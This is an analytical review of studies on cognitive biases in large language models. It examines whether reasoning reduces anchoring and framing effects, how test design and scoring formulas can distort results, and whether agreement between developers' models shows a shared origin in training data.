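Dual-process theories in psychology give a reason to expect training a model to reason, a kind of post-training, to reduce its biases. These theories attribute anchoring, framing and similar errors to fast, intuitive judgment, which slower, more deliberate thinking can override. If the steps a reasoning model writes before answering work like human deliberation, its biases should shrink as it reasons for longer. The evidence fits this prediction on some questions about risk and framing, but not on anchoring.

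### Varying the amount of reasoning

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* is the most direct test. It uses 30 management scenarios from Malberg and colleagues' collection, five for each of six biases: anchoring, framing, loss aversion, availability, confirmation bias, and escalation of commitment (sticking with a failing plan because one has already invested in it). Seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba gave 12,350 answers, ten for each version of a scenario at each setting.

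The study compared each developer's reasoning model with a counterpart that did not reason. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, the counterpart was the same model with reasoning switched off. Reasoning cannot be switched off in DeepSeek-R1 or the reasoning version of Qwen3, so their counterparts were separate models, which may differ in other ways too.

The study also set a limit on how many tokens (pieces of words) each reasoning model could use before answering. The limits had little to do with how much the models actually wrote:

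| Model | Reasoning off | Limit of 1,024 | Limit of 4,096 | Limit of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | not possible | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | not possible | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

(The figures are average reasoning tokens per answer.)

All the requests went through OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to different companies' models. Claude stayed within its reasoning limits but never came close to the larger ones. OpenAI's models accept only a general level of effort, so OpenRouter converted the limits to effort levels, and all three limits produced about the same amount of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the limits. At the lowest one, 79 percent of R1's answers and 52 percent of Qwen3's went over. GPT-5.1 stayed just as biased when its limit was eight times as large,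 but it used almost the same number of tokens in both cases (116 and 118), so the result doesn't show whether more reasoning reduces bias. The study therefore based its analysis on the tokens actually used.

The reasoning models were no less biased than their non-reasoning counterparts. The bias score is the shift in the average answer as a share of the whole scale. It ignores direction because the models moved the opposite way from people on most of these biases. The score averaged 0.299 with reasoning and 0.243 without for GPT-5.1, 0.275 and 0.249 for the two DeepSeek models, and 0.301 and 0.287 for the two Qwen models. Claude's score was also higher with reasoning, by about 0.03. Across the four families, the score was 0.031 higher on average with reasoning, about a third of a step on an 11-step scale. This difference could easily be chance (p = .157).

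The 95 percent confidence interval for the average difference runs from −0.010 to +0.074, so it is consistent with at most a very small overall reduction in bias on scenarios like these. But the average combines six biases, so reasoning could have reduced one and increased another. The intervals for three of the four families are also wider, and Qwen's includes a reduction of 0.046, about a sixth of its score without reasoning. Thirty scenarios are therefore too few to rule out a modest benefit for one family or one bias. As with Malberg and colleagues' unsigned averages, a reasoning model could also get a higher bias score simply because its answers vary more.

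Bias did not reliably fall as the models reasoned for longer, either. Claude gives the best evidence, because its reasoning ranged from nothing to several hundred tokens and its bias score stayed flat. GPT-5.1's score rose with the number of tokens, but this only repeats the comparison between reasoning and no reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, two ways of estimating the trend give opposite directions. These two models also set the length of their own reasoning, and may have reasoned longest about the scenarios that were hardest for them. None of the models averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any scenario, so the study did not test much longer reasoning.

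Instructing models to restate every number in the prompt before answering did seem to reduce anchoring slightly. The anchoring score fell in all five anchoring scenarios, by an average of 0.015 from a typical score of about 0.16, but the reduction narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .057). Even if the effect is real, about nine-tenths of the anchoring remained.

### Reasoning about gambles

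Ge and colleagues found a much larger effect of reasoning. They gave 20 models three pairs of gambles, such as an 80 percent chance of winning 5,000 against 3,500 for certain. They made 324 questions from the three pairs by reordering the options, turning the gains into losses, asking for different kinds of explanation, and sometimes replacing the odds with a list of past payoffs. They compared the models with 360 people and with a rule that always picks the option worth more on average.

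The seven commercial models fell into two groups. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which all reason, correlated with the rule's at 0.86 or more. Those of GPT-4.1, DeepSeek's chat model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 correlated with it at less than 0.5. Any two models in the same group correlated at more than 0.8, while models from different groups usually correlated at 0.6 or less. GPT-5.1 chose more like DeepSeek-R1 than like OpenAI's own GPT-4.1, so on these questions whether a model reasons mattered more than who made it. Neither group chose much like people, as no model correlated with the human answers at more than 0.42.

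Ge and colleagues also report that framing affected the conversational models but not the reasoning ones. However, they use "framing" in an unusual way. In the loss version of the example above, the choice is between an 80 percent chance of losing 5,000 and a certain loss of 3,500. Those are different outcomes, whereas 200 people saved out of 600 and 400 people dead are the same outcome in different words. A model that goes by average payoffs should switch here. It should take the gamble when it stands to win, since 4,000 is more than 3,500, and the certain loss when it stands to lose. The measure of consistency reflects this:

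consistency = 1 − average of |P(gain) − (1 − P(loss))|

where P(gain) and P(loss) are the shares of answers that pick the gamble in each version. A model that follows the rule has P(gain) = 1 and P(loss) = 0, and gets a perfect score of 1.

But the formula also gives the classic human pattern a perfect score. Someone who takes the sure gain and then gambles to avoid the sure loss has P(gain) = 0 and P(loss) = 1, which gives 1. A group that splits evenly both times also scores 1. Only sticking with the same option lowers the score. This may be why people scored as less sensitive to framing than the conversational models, a result that surprised Ge and colleagues.

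Two of their other results are better evidence that reasoning helps. The reasoning models closely matched the payoff rule, which makes the opposite choices to the human pattern in the example above. They also gave nearly the same answers whichever option came first. The order strongly influenced the conversational models, although it clearly shouldn't matter.

No one has yet tested reasoning models on true rewordings. Chandramouli and Gernand have suitable scenarios, but they switched off Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning so that it would answer directly like the other five models. Running the same scenarios on Gemini with reasoning on and off would be an easy way to test this.

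### Is it the training or the written steps?

Ge and colleagues tested conversational and reasoning versions of three open models, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 30B and Olmo 3 7B. Each time, the reasoning version was closer to the payoff rule. In Olmo 3, the two versions already differed after instruction tuning, the first stage of post-training. The later stages, preference training and reinforcement learning, had no systematic effect.

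Olmo 3's developer built the conversational version by further training that first-stage reasoning model. The later training may have removed the rule-like choices, or the conversational version may have just stopped writing out its calculations. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because the reasoning and conversational models differ both in their training and in what they write before answering.

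Asking the conversational models for a mathematical explanation often left their choices further from the payoff rule than asking for a single sentence did. But the prompt asked for a choice "plus" an explanation, so a model could choose first and do the arithmetic afterwards, when it could no longer affect the choice.

Tests with past payoffs suggest that reasoning helps less when the arithmetic is harder. In these tests, the models saw 20 or 100 earlier results for each option instead of the odds. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 still mostly followed the rule, but most of the open reasoning models followed it much less closely. We would expect this if reasoning helps by letting a model calculate, because averaging a hundred numbers is harder than multiplying two.

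### Qwen and Llama with DeepSeek's reasoning

For a wider set of biases, the best comparison comes from six models that DeepSeek made by training other companies' Qwen and Llama models to imitate its larger model, DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek trained them on 800,000 examples prepared with R1, according to DeepInfra's *DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B*. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes R1 itself.

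*The Bias is in the Details* tested all six, along with ordinary Qwen and Llama models of the same sizes. The pairs below were calculated for this report from the paper's published scores. Each cell gives the ordinary model's resistance score, then the score of the model trained on R1's reasoning. A higher score means less bias.

| Pair | Framing | Prospect theory | Confirmation | Anchoring | Average, 8 biases |
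|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.132 → 0.355 | 0.372 → 0.550 | 0.861 → 0.532 | 0.559 → 0.493 | 0.456 → 0.477 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.358 → 0.686 | 0.617 → 0.674 | 0.951 → 0.702 | 0.580 → 0.613 | 0.611 → 0.607 |
| Llama 8B | 0.415 → 0.705 | 0.512 → 0.573 | 0.919 → 0.783 | 0.542 → 0.551 | 0.613 → 0.632 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.365 → 0.826 | 0.645 → 0.677 | 0.995 → 0.974 | 0.703 → 0.690 | 0.663 → 0.710 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.602 → 0.865 | 0.664 → 0.722 | 0.922 → 0.963 | 0.723 → 0.728 | 0.694 → 0.780 |
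| Llama 70B | 0.697 → 0.717 | 0.635 → 0.693 | 0.983 → 0.983 | 0.650 → 0.624 | 0.740 → 0.738 |

Resistance to framing rises in every pair, by 0.26 on average, although the rise in Llama 70B is very small. Resistance on the prospect theory questions also rises in every pair, but by much less. Resistance to anchoring rises slightly in three pairs and falls slightly in the other three, by at most 0.066.

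Across all the paper's models, reasoning training is also more strongly associated with framing scores than with the other two biases. Whether a model has it accounts for 21.5 percent of the variation in framing scores, 3.8 percent for prospect theory, and less than 1 percent for anchoring. The framing result also appears without R1's examples. Alibaba's own reasoning model, QwQ-32B, scores 0.818 on framing, compared with 0.602 for the ordinary Qwen of the same size.

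In five of the six pairs, though, the two models probably differ in more than R1's examples. The ordinary models in the table are presumably the developers' chat versions, but according to DeepSeek, the two smallest Qwen models started from versions specialized in mathematics, and Llama 8B and the two larger Qwen models started from base models. Only Llama 70B started from a finished chat model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

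Framing barely changed in the cleanest pair, Llama 70B, so some of the improvement in the other five may come from their different starting points. Llama 70B had less room to improve than most, but Qwen 32B started only a little lower and gained 0.263. It is hard to conclude more from a single pair of this kind.

Confirmation scores fell among the three smallest models, perhaps because reasoning leads small models away from good answers. The fall could also be an artifact of the scoring, because the program that reads the replies searches the text for each option, and a long chain of reasoning may mention all of them. Random misreadings would lower very high scores and raise very low ones, which is roughly what happened in the small pairs. They can't account for the framing scores of 0.826 and 0.865 in the larger Qwen models, because picking at random scores only 0.50 to 0.67 when one option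 out of two or three is the biased one.

### Why framing and not anchoring?

A likely reason is that a model can work out the answers to some of these questions. In the framing question about the two surgeons, subtracting the 11 percent mortality rate from 100 shows who has the better record. The prospect theory questions and Ge and colleagues' gambles similarly require comparing averages. In an anchoring question, the model often has to estimate a fact, such as the population of Florida, and if it doesn't know the figure, it can't calculate it. The management scenarios in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* mostly require judgment rather than calculation, which would explain why reasoning made so little difference there.

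Huang and colleagues' anchoring results seem to count against this explanation, because the two reasoning models were anchored on the fewest questions. But both were also very large, and size alone could be the reason. Switching reasoning on and off in one large model, on the same unfamiliar questions, would separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of size.

### Does reasoning make families more alike?

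Reasoning before answering removes the biases on gambles with stated odds, where reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek all converge on the option with the higher average payoff. But models from different developers can resemble one another without reasoning. Conversational models also became more alike when Ge and colleagues gave them past payoffs instead of odds.

On the wider set of biases, R1 training did not consistently make Qwen and Llama more alike, even though the models all learned from the same teacher. The correlation between the eight scores of Qwen 7B and Llama 8B is 0.93 for the ordinary versions but only 0.55 for the R1-trained ones. For the larger models, Qwen 32B and Llama 70B, it rises from 0.81 to 0.93. Neither change is strong evidence, because there are only eight biases and the R1-trained Qwen 7B started from a mathematics model.

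Reasoning did not consistently bring Qwen and Llama closer together, even on framing. It raised both families' framing scores, but the gap between them shrank from 0.057 to 0.019 in the smaller models and grew from 0.095 to 0.148 in the larger ones. On anchoring, the gap widened at both sizes.

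## How much of the agreement do the tests produce?

Two companies' models can give the same biased answer because they share a bias, or because the test steers both toward that answer. A flawed test can also hide a bias the models share.

### Famous experiments

The Linda problem may be in the training data of models from different developers, which could then all give the usual human answer from memory. This contamination can look like a shared bias. Researchers can check for it by changing an experiment's content but not its structure, or by telling the model which experiment it is in and seeing whether its answers change.

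The study that asked gpt-oss-120b about invented quantities also adapted a conformity experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people say which of three lines matches another after several actors have all given the same wrong answer. People go along with the actors in about a third of trials. When the prompt presented this as a routine task, gpt-oss-120b and two Llama models almost never followed the group. When the prompt named the experiment, gpt-oss-120b followed the group in 83 percent of trials, while the Llama models still ignored it.

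Llama 3.3 70B's conformity rate rose to 46 percent when the prompt named the experiment and described the model as cooperative and fond of group harmony. But the rate was only 4 percent when strings of symbols replaced the lines, as we would expect if the model had been recalling that particular experiment. The same change lowered gpt-oss-120b's rate only from 97 to 86 percent. If the researchers had used only the original lines, both models would have seemed to conform for the same reason.

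Contamination explains the framing results less well. When the prompt didn't name the experiment, gpt-oss-120b almost always chose the sure option, under both gain and loss wording. When the prompt did name it, the gap between the two wordings was 62 percentage points on the disease problem and 79 points on an invented problem. Memory of the published percentages can't explain a larger effect on new content, though the model may have learned how framing experiments generally turn out. There was only one scenario of each kind, so the difference between 62 and 79 may not mean much.

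Contamination is therefore a serious worry for tests that reuse a famous problem. It is a smaller worry for the management scenarios from Malberg and colleagues, which were new in 2024, although several of the templates closely follow well-known experiments. Malberg and colleagues asked others not to train models on the scenarios, but the collection is public, so developers of more recent models may have done so anyway.

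### An option's position

Models may also agree because they favor the same position in a list. *CogBias* gave three models multiple-choice opinion questions from a collection that Tjuatja and colleagues built to study response biases in surveys. GPT-4o mini picked the first option 79.0 percent of the time, Llama 3.3 70B 77.1 percent and Qwen2.5 72B 77.6 percent. Few results in this field are so similar across three developers. Picking at random would select the first option 36.8 percent of the time.

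However, these figures don't show that position was the cause. The first option may often have been the one that the models preferred for its content. Suppose that a model ignores the content of a share q of the questions and picks the first option, and that on the rest it picks the first option no more often than chance. Then

q + (1 − q) × 0.368 = 0.78

and q is about 0.65. The models would have to be ignoring the content of about two-thirds of the questions, which seems too many.

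Another test in the same study measures the effect of position more directly by presenting the same two items in both orders. Reversing the order changed the choice in 30 percent of comparisons for GPT-4o mini, 56 percent for Llama and 66 percent for Qwen. The three models looked almost identical when the options weren't reversed, but here the rate for Qwen is more than twice that for GPT-4o mini. The tasks are different, so the two sets of results aren't strictly comparable.

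The study's summary measure, "position independence", has a related problem. It equals 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|, where p is the share of questions on which a model picks the first option. On the survey questions, a model that picks at random would score 0.74, while one that picks the first option half the time, which is well above chance, would score a perfect 1.

A model that picks the first option regardless of content appears unbiased in a matched pair with the options in the same order, because it gives the same answer twice. In a test that counts biased answers to single questions, the same model appears highly biased if the biased option comes first. Malberg and colleagues reversed the options in a random half of their tests, which keeps position from favoring one end of the scale. But if a model ignored the content of a question, reversing the options can't show how it would have responded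 to that content.

Labels can also affect a model's answers. In *Cognitive Biases, Task Complexity, and Result Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Mina, Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues examine four response habits, including a preference for common tokens, in base and instruction-tuned models. Models from every developer could share that preference, since the same words are common in everyone's training text. This would be a real similarity, but it would not be evidence about anchoring or framing.

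### One writer and one template

Malberg and colleagues tested GPT-4o on scenarios it had written. They acknowledge that this might give it an unfair advantage but expect the effect to be small. GPT-4o had no obvious advantage in their results, with an average unsigned score of 0.37, against 0.36 for all the models. Huang and colleagues' anchoring questions are less reassuring. DeepSeek-R1 drafted them and was among the least anchored models, though its size may be the reason.

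The templates matter more than the writer. All 1,000 tests for each bias use the same pair of templates. The scenarios are fairly varied by the usual measures. On a scale where 1 means that two texts are practically the same, the average similarity between tests is 0.54, compared with 0.65 and 0.58 in two other collections. But the underlying question stays the same, so a flaw in a template affects all 1,000 tests and every model that takes them.

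The test for information bias, the urge to gather information that can't change a decision, may be flawed. The control prompt describes a planned course of action and asks how confident the model is about going ahead. The treatment prompt asks whether it needs more information. High confidence and a strong need for information count as bias. But a model that tends to answer both questions near the top of the scale would also get a positive score, and a manager can sensibly be confident in a plan and still want to know more. All 20 models scored between 0.29 and 0.70 on this test, and the average of 0.54 is the highest of the 30 biases. The test's design may therefore account for much of the survey's most strongly shared bias.

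The survivorship test has a different problem, because it can count correct reasoning as bias. The control prompt gives the percentages of good and bad candidates who have a trait, which are about equal, such as 93 and 92 percent. The treatment prompt gives only the percentage for good candidates. In both cases, the model rates how useful the trait is for telling the two groups apart. The second percentage shows that the trait is useless, so a model that reasons correctly should rate it lower in the control, and the test scores that difference as bias. Across the Llama 3.1 models, the score rises from 0.39 at 8 billion parameters to 0.73 at 70 billion and 0.82 at 405 billion, while the two smaller Llama 3.2 models score about 0.1. Greater skill with percentages may explain some of that rise.

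In the published version, Malberg and colleagues explain that they revised their test designs until they all agreed that each one was valid. This process can catch errors of logic, but people who know what a test should measure can easily miss what else it measures.

### Forced choices and lost answers

Most of these tests have fixed options, which limit the mistakes a model can make. If the only options are the correct answer and the wrong answer people usually give, every error will look human-like. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, in *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, separated human-like errors from other errors and found that the models' errors were inconsistent and mostly unlike human ones. A low score on a classic reasoning problem is therefore poor evidence of a shared human bias. The finding is compatible with the evidence that models shift in the human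 direction when an anchor or a frame changes, because that evidence concerns average shifts.

Models sometimes fail to choose an option, which can make their results misleading. Malberg and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 1B did so in 33 percent of their tests, yet it ranked among the least biased models. They suspect that its behavior has little to do with good reasoning. Refusals can be just as misleading. In the study that adapted Asch's experiment, gpt-oss-120b also had to divide points between members of two groups. When the prompt named the experiment and used the original groups, the model refused 24 percent of the time without an assigned personality and about 2 percent of the time with one. Refusals therefore removed a larger share of answers from one condition than from the other, which could skew any comparison of favoritism between them.

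Those researchers nearly missed the refusals. Their program searched for phrases with straight apostrophes, but the model wrote curly ones, so the program recorded refusals as unreadable answers. Details like this can easily differ between developers' models and create a false difference in their results.

Numeric replies can also be misread. In Malberg and colleagues' anchoring test, option 1 is 0 percent, option 2 is 10 percent, and so on up to option 11. If a model replies "10", the reply may mean 10 percent, which is option 2, or option 10, which is 90 percent. A program that checks only whether the number is a possible option will reject a reply of 40 but accept a reply of 10. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, the non-reasoning Qwen3 gave a quantity instead of an option number in 7.2 percent of its replies, mostly on anchoring questions. The study excluded those replies, which was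 safer than guessing what they meant, but this removed data mainly from one model and one bias.

Malberg and colleagues instead had each model read its own written reply and pick out the option it had chosen. This works better for free-form answers, but a weak model can make mistakes both in answering and in identifying which option it chose.

### Biased compared with what?

A count of biased answers means little without a baseline. *The Bias is in the Details* has no control prompts and reports rates from 17.8 to 57.3 percent. With two options, guessing would give the "biased" answer half the time, so the highest rate is only slightly worse than guessing. The lowest rate could also occur without bias. An unbiased model that doesn't understand 36 percent of the questions and guesses on those would give the biased answer 18 percent of the time.

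A control prompt that leaves out the biasing feature would help separate guessing from bias. If a model chooses the biased option 30 percent of the time with or without that feature, there is no sign of bias. If the rate falls from 30 to 5 percent without it, the bias is large. Two developers' models can therefore both choose the biased option 30 percent of the time when only one of them shows bias.

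### A reversal that may be a minus sign

Scoring can even change the measured direction of a bias. In Malberg and colleagues' survey, the average framing score was 0.41 in the human direction. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* used items from the same collection and reports an average of −0.336, with negative averages for all seven models. Taken literally, the negative scores mean that newer models rate something more favorably when the prompt describes its bad side. That would be odd, since Lior and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both found that the models they tested shifted in the human direction.

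The two scoring formulas suggest a simpler explanation. In the framing test, the control prompt uses positive wording, the treatment prompt uses negative wording, and the model gives a rating on a seven-step scale. Suppose it answers 6 in the control and 4 in the treatment, as a person might, and that the direction parameter k is +1. Then

Malberg and colleagues: k × (control − treatment) / larger answer = (6 − 4)/6 = +0.33

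*The Long Road*: k × (treatment − control) / (number of options − 1) = (4 − 6)/6 = −0.33

The two formulas subtract in opposite orders, so if both studies use the same k, the same pair of answers gets opposite signs. *The Long Road* reports applying the collection's k "as specified" and interprets positive scores as a shift in the human direction. But if the collection's k was set for the other order of subtraction, a positive score would mean a shift away from the human direction.

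The appendix to Malberg and colleagues' paper describes each test in enough detail to work out which k their formula needs, and what *The Long Road*'s formula would do with it:

| Bias | What changes in the treatment | Human-like change in the answer | k needed | Sign in *The Long Road*, same k | Score it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Wording becomes negative | Falls | +1 | Negative | −0.336 |
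| Confirmation | The model has already decided | Falls | +1 | Negative | −0.139 |
| Escalation | Someone else made the decision | Rises | −1 | Negative | −0.070 |
| Availability | A recent example appears | Rises | −1 | Negative | −0.035 |
| Loss aversion | The two options swap places | Follows the sure option | Depends on order | Negative | −0.586 |
| Anchoring | A number appears | Moves toward the number | +1, with a reference point | Positive if the number is high | +0.163 |

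(The values of k assume that a higher answer means more of what the question asks about: a better rating, more relevant arguments, more willingness to change the decision, or a higher probability.)

All five scores that should be negative are negative. Anchoring is the only bias that *The Long Road* found in the human direction and the only one of the six for which simple subtraction does not work. A low anchor should lower the answer and a high one should raise it, so the test needs to measure each answer's distance from the anchor. Malberg and colleagues' full formula allows for such a reference point, but *The Long Road*'s published formula does not.

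Anchoring also provides the best reason for doubt. The average and test statistic in *The Long Road* imply that all five of its anchoring items had positive scores. If its program ignored the reference point, all five anchors must have raised the answers. That is possible but unlikely if high and low anchors were equally common.

*The Long Road* offers other explanations for the conflict. Its models are newer, it drew ten answers per prompt instead of one, and it used only five items per bias. It also suggests that heavy preference training may have pushed models past neutrality, and that the loss aversion result is what we would expect from a model that maximizes its average payoff. But that last suggestion depends on the payoffs in the test. The appendix describes a choice between a sure gain of *a* and a coin toss that wins λ × *a* or loses *a*, with λ above 2. The coin toss is worth *a*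 × (λ − 1)/2 on average, which beats the sure gain only if λ is above 3. When λ is between 2 and 3, a payoff-maximizing model would take the sure gain and the test would score it as loss-averse.

The sign explanation seems more likely than a real reversal, but the formulas alone don't prove it, because a program can change the sign of k before using it. The code for both studies is public, and running the framing example above through both programs would show which explanation is right.

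*CogBias* scores tests from the same collection in a third way, as the average shift from control to treatment in percentage points. The averages are also negative (−4.3 for GPT-4o mini, −7.7 for Llama and −2.7 for Qwen), but they don't show a reversal either. A human-like response lowers the answer in the framing test and raises it in the availability test, so human-like responses can cancel out when raw shifts are averaged across biases.

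If the signs in *The Long Road* are wrong, its results on the size of bias still stand, because size doesn't depend on the sign. That includes the finding that reasoning didn't reduce the size of bias. Its seven models would then match Malberg and colleagues' models on the direction of most biases. There would also be less reason to think anchoring has a separate cause, since it would no longer be the only bias that runs in the human direction. The signed scores of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 became slightly more negative as they reasoned for longer, which would then probably mean that reasoning had made them slightly more human-like.

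### Do models prefer the status quo or change?

The models Malberg and colleagues tested leaned toward change on average. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports the opposite for 11 models across nearly 55,000 prompts about cars, recipes, home heating and climate policy. When asked whether to go ahead with a plan, the models answered "yes" 70 percent of the time if the plan was already in place and 34 percent if it was new.

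A general preference for "yes" or "no" can't explain this gap. Suppose the models are otherwise evenly split, but lean toward "yes" by y points and toward whatever is already in place by s points. Then 50 + y + s = 70 and 50 + y − s = 34, so s = 18 and y = 2. If the existing and new plans were otherwise similar, nearly all of the difference from an even split comes from whether the plan was already in place. The university's announcement doesn't show that they were similar. If the existing plans were better or more familiar, some of the 18 points would be due to that.

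Malberg and colleagues' test deals with this problem by presenting the same two options twice, with a different one labeled as the status quo each time. A model that prefers an option for its content will choose it both times and score near zero, so only a model that follows or avoids the label gets a large score.

The two tests also pose different problems. In Malberg and colleagues' test, a manager has to choose between two options, and the need to choose may suggest that the current arrangement isn't good enough. The Waterloo question concerns a single plan. Ending a plan that is already running can waste money and disrupt people, and its existence suggests that somebody once thought it worthwhile. A model could reasonably favor change in the first situation and continuity in the second.

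Part of the Waterloo study uses "status quo" in yet another sense, to mean what most people already do. The models recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway, where the cars sell very well, than to users in Canada. In both countries, the models recommended electric cars less often than people buy them. This suggests caution about new technology, but a recommendation isn't a sales forecast, so there is no obvious reason for the two percentages to match.

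The results are therefore compatible, because "status quo bias" refers to at least two different measurements here. According to the University of Waterloo, the models responded similarly, so models from several developers can lean together toward the status quo on one test and, on average, toward change on another. Someone who saw only one test could easily conclude that the models share a fixed attitude to change.

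### What a fair comparison needs

The most useful addition would be a group of human volunteers who take the same test as the models. A reversed sign would then be obvious, because the volunteers would seem to have the opposite of a well-known human bias. Their answers would also show whether a template such as the one for information bias measures anything that psychologists would recognize.

The questions should come from several writers and use several templates for each bias, with content that no model could have memorized. The test should present the options in every order, or at least in forward and reverse order, and use more than one set of labels. It should allow answers such as "neither" or "I don't know", and report refusals and unreadable replies separately for each model. People should read a sample of each model's replies to check that the scoring program classified them correctly.

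Each bias test also needs a placebo pair, two prompts that differ in some trivial way that shouldn't cause the bias. For anchoring, the slot machine could show one row of letters in the first prompt and a different row in the second. If answers from different developers' models shift as much on the placebo as on the real test, the bias score measures sensitivity to any change in the prompt.

Finally, researchers should measure how well each model agrees with itself. They can divide the questions for each bias into two halves, calculate a bias profile from each half, and correlate the two profiles. This correlation is the test's reliability for that model, and it limits how strongly two models can appear to agree:

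observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability for A × reliability for B)

If a test's reliability is 0.5 for both models, even identical bias profiles will correlate at only about 0.5. A correlation of 0.4 between models from different developers would then be close to the highest the test could show, but on a test with a reliability of 0.9, it would mean that the models' biases really differ.

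## If models from different developers agree, does that show a common origin in data?

Agreement between models can't by itself show that their biases have a common origin in data. People who argue for that origin usually reason that models from OpenAI, Google and Meta make the same human-like mistakes and all learned from human text, so the mistakes came from the text. That may be right for some biases, but models could come to agree in at least five ways.

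### Five explanations and what they predict

Models from different developers may share a bias because they were trained on some of the same documents, such as web pages about the Linda problem. They could also share it without having any training documents in common, if the people who wrote those documents had the same habits of thought.

Developers may also have trained on other models' outputs, on purpose or because chatbots wrote some of the web pages they collected. Their post-training may be similar, since many developers reward the same kinds of answer. Their models have similar architectures, and nearly all process text in order, which Wu and colleagues argue is enough to produce anchoring. The tests may also have flaws that lead any competent model to the same "biased" answer.

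| Explanation | Agreement should be strongest between | Agreement should weaken when |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping human text | Models that read similar human text, including base models | The training text lacks the human habit |
| Other models' outputs | A model and its particular teacher | The training text is older than chatbots |
| Similar post-training | Finished assistants | Base models take the test |
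| Similar architecture | Models of one design, whatever they read | A different design learns from the same text |
| Shared flaws in tests | All models that take the same test | Other people write new questions in new formats |

If post-training causes the agreement, base models from different developers should agree less than the assistants built from them. If human text causes it, the base models should already agree, but similar architectures would also make them agree. To separate the effects of text and architecture, researchers would have to vary one while keeping the other fixed. The cross-tuning experiment couldn't do this because its base models differed in both.

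Tendencies that people lack, such as answering "no" to moral dilemmas, point to similar post-training or other models' outputs.

Binz and Schulz found a framing effect in GPT-3 months before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT's outputs can't have caused that effect. Those outputs could still have made later models more alike.

### How much agreement would chance produce?

Two models that are both often biased will agree often even if they have nothing else in common. Suppose each chooses the biased option on 70 percent of items, independently of the other. Both choose it on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of items, and both avoid it on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent, so they agree on 58 percent. If the observed agreement is 65 percent, then

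chance-corrected agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.65 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.17

A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agree. The 65 percent agreement is only about a sixth of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

The score can't always reach 1. If one model is biased on 90 percent of items and the other on 70 percent, they must disagree on at least 20 percent. They would agree on 66 percent by chance and can agree on at most 80 percent, so the score can't exceed 0.41. A low score may just mean that one model is more biased than the other.

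The calculation also assumes that every item is equally likely to draw a biased answer. Suppose instead that each model gives the biased answer 95 percent of the time on half the items and 45 percent of the time on the other half. Each model is still biased on 70 percent of items overall, and the two still answer any given item independently. They now agree on 90.5 percent of the first half and 50.5 percent of the second, or 70.5 percent overall, which gives a corrected score of about 0.30. That is higher than the 0.17 above, even though knowing one model's answer to a given item doesn't help predict the other's.

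### Why bias profiles correlate

A correlation between two models' whole bias profiles also doesn't by itself show a common origin in data. In *The Bias is in the Details*, the 45 models' resistance scores average 0.88 for confirmation bias but only 0.47 for representativeness, so any two models with roughly typical scores will have correlated profiles.

To remove this effect, we can subtract each bias's average from every model's score and correlate what is left. GPT-4.1 scores 0.810 on framing and the average is 0.526, so its adjusted score is +0.284. The paper doesn't make this comparison, but its published scores give these correlations for four large models:

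| Pair | Original scores | After subtracting averages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | −0.43 |

The average correlation falls from 0.77 to 0.23. Most of the apparent similarity came from tests that were easy or hard for all the models. With only eight biases, the remaining correlation depends heavily on individual ones. GPT-4.1 and Llama do far better than average on overattribution (by 0.32 and 0.26), while Claude does slightly worse. This accounts for much of the difference between their correlations.

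However, if every model has a strong representativeness bias, subtracting averages removes that too, because the subtraction doesn't distinguish a bias that all models share from a test that is hard. The adjusted correlations therefore show only whether two models resemble each other more than they resemble models in general. A control prompt avoids this problem.

### Shared errors on exam questions

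The largest studies of similarity between developers' models use multiple-choice exam questions rather than tests of cognitive bias. These questions have known answers, and hundreds of models have already been tested on them.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used two public rankings, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions, and one with 349 models and 12,032 questions:

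| Ranking | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford), 71 models | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face, 349 models | 42% | 13% |

Almost every pair of models agreed more often than they would by picking at random, but random picking treats all wrong options as equally attractive, which they rarely are. If three wrong options receive 70, 20 and 10 percent of mistaken answers, two independent models that are both wrong will agree 54 percent of the time (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01), close to HELM's 60 percent.

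Kim and colleagues also found that, on HELM, agreement was about 2 points higher when two models had the same developer and about 13 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face ranking, having the same developer added about 7 points, having the same basic architecture added about 8, and above-average accuracy in both models added about 5. Models with the same architecture often share pretraining too, so those 8 points can't all be attributed to architecture.

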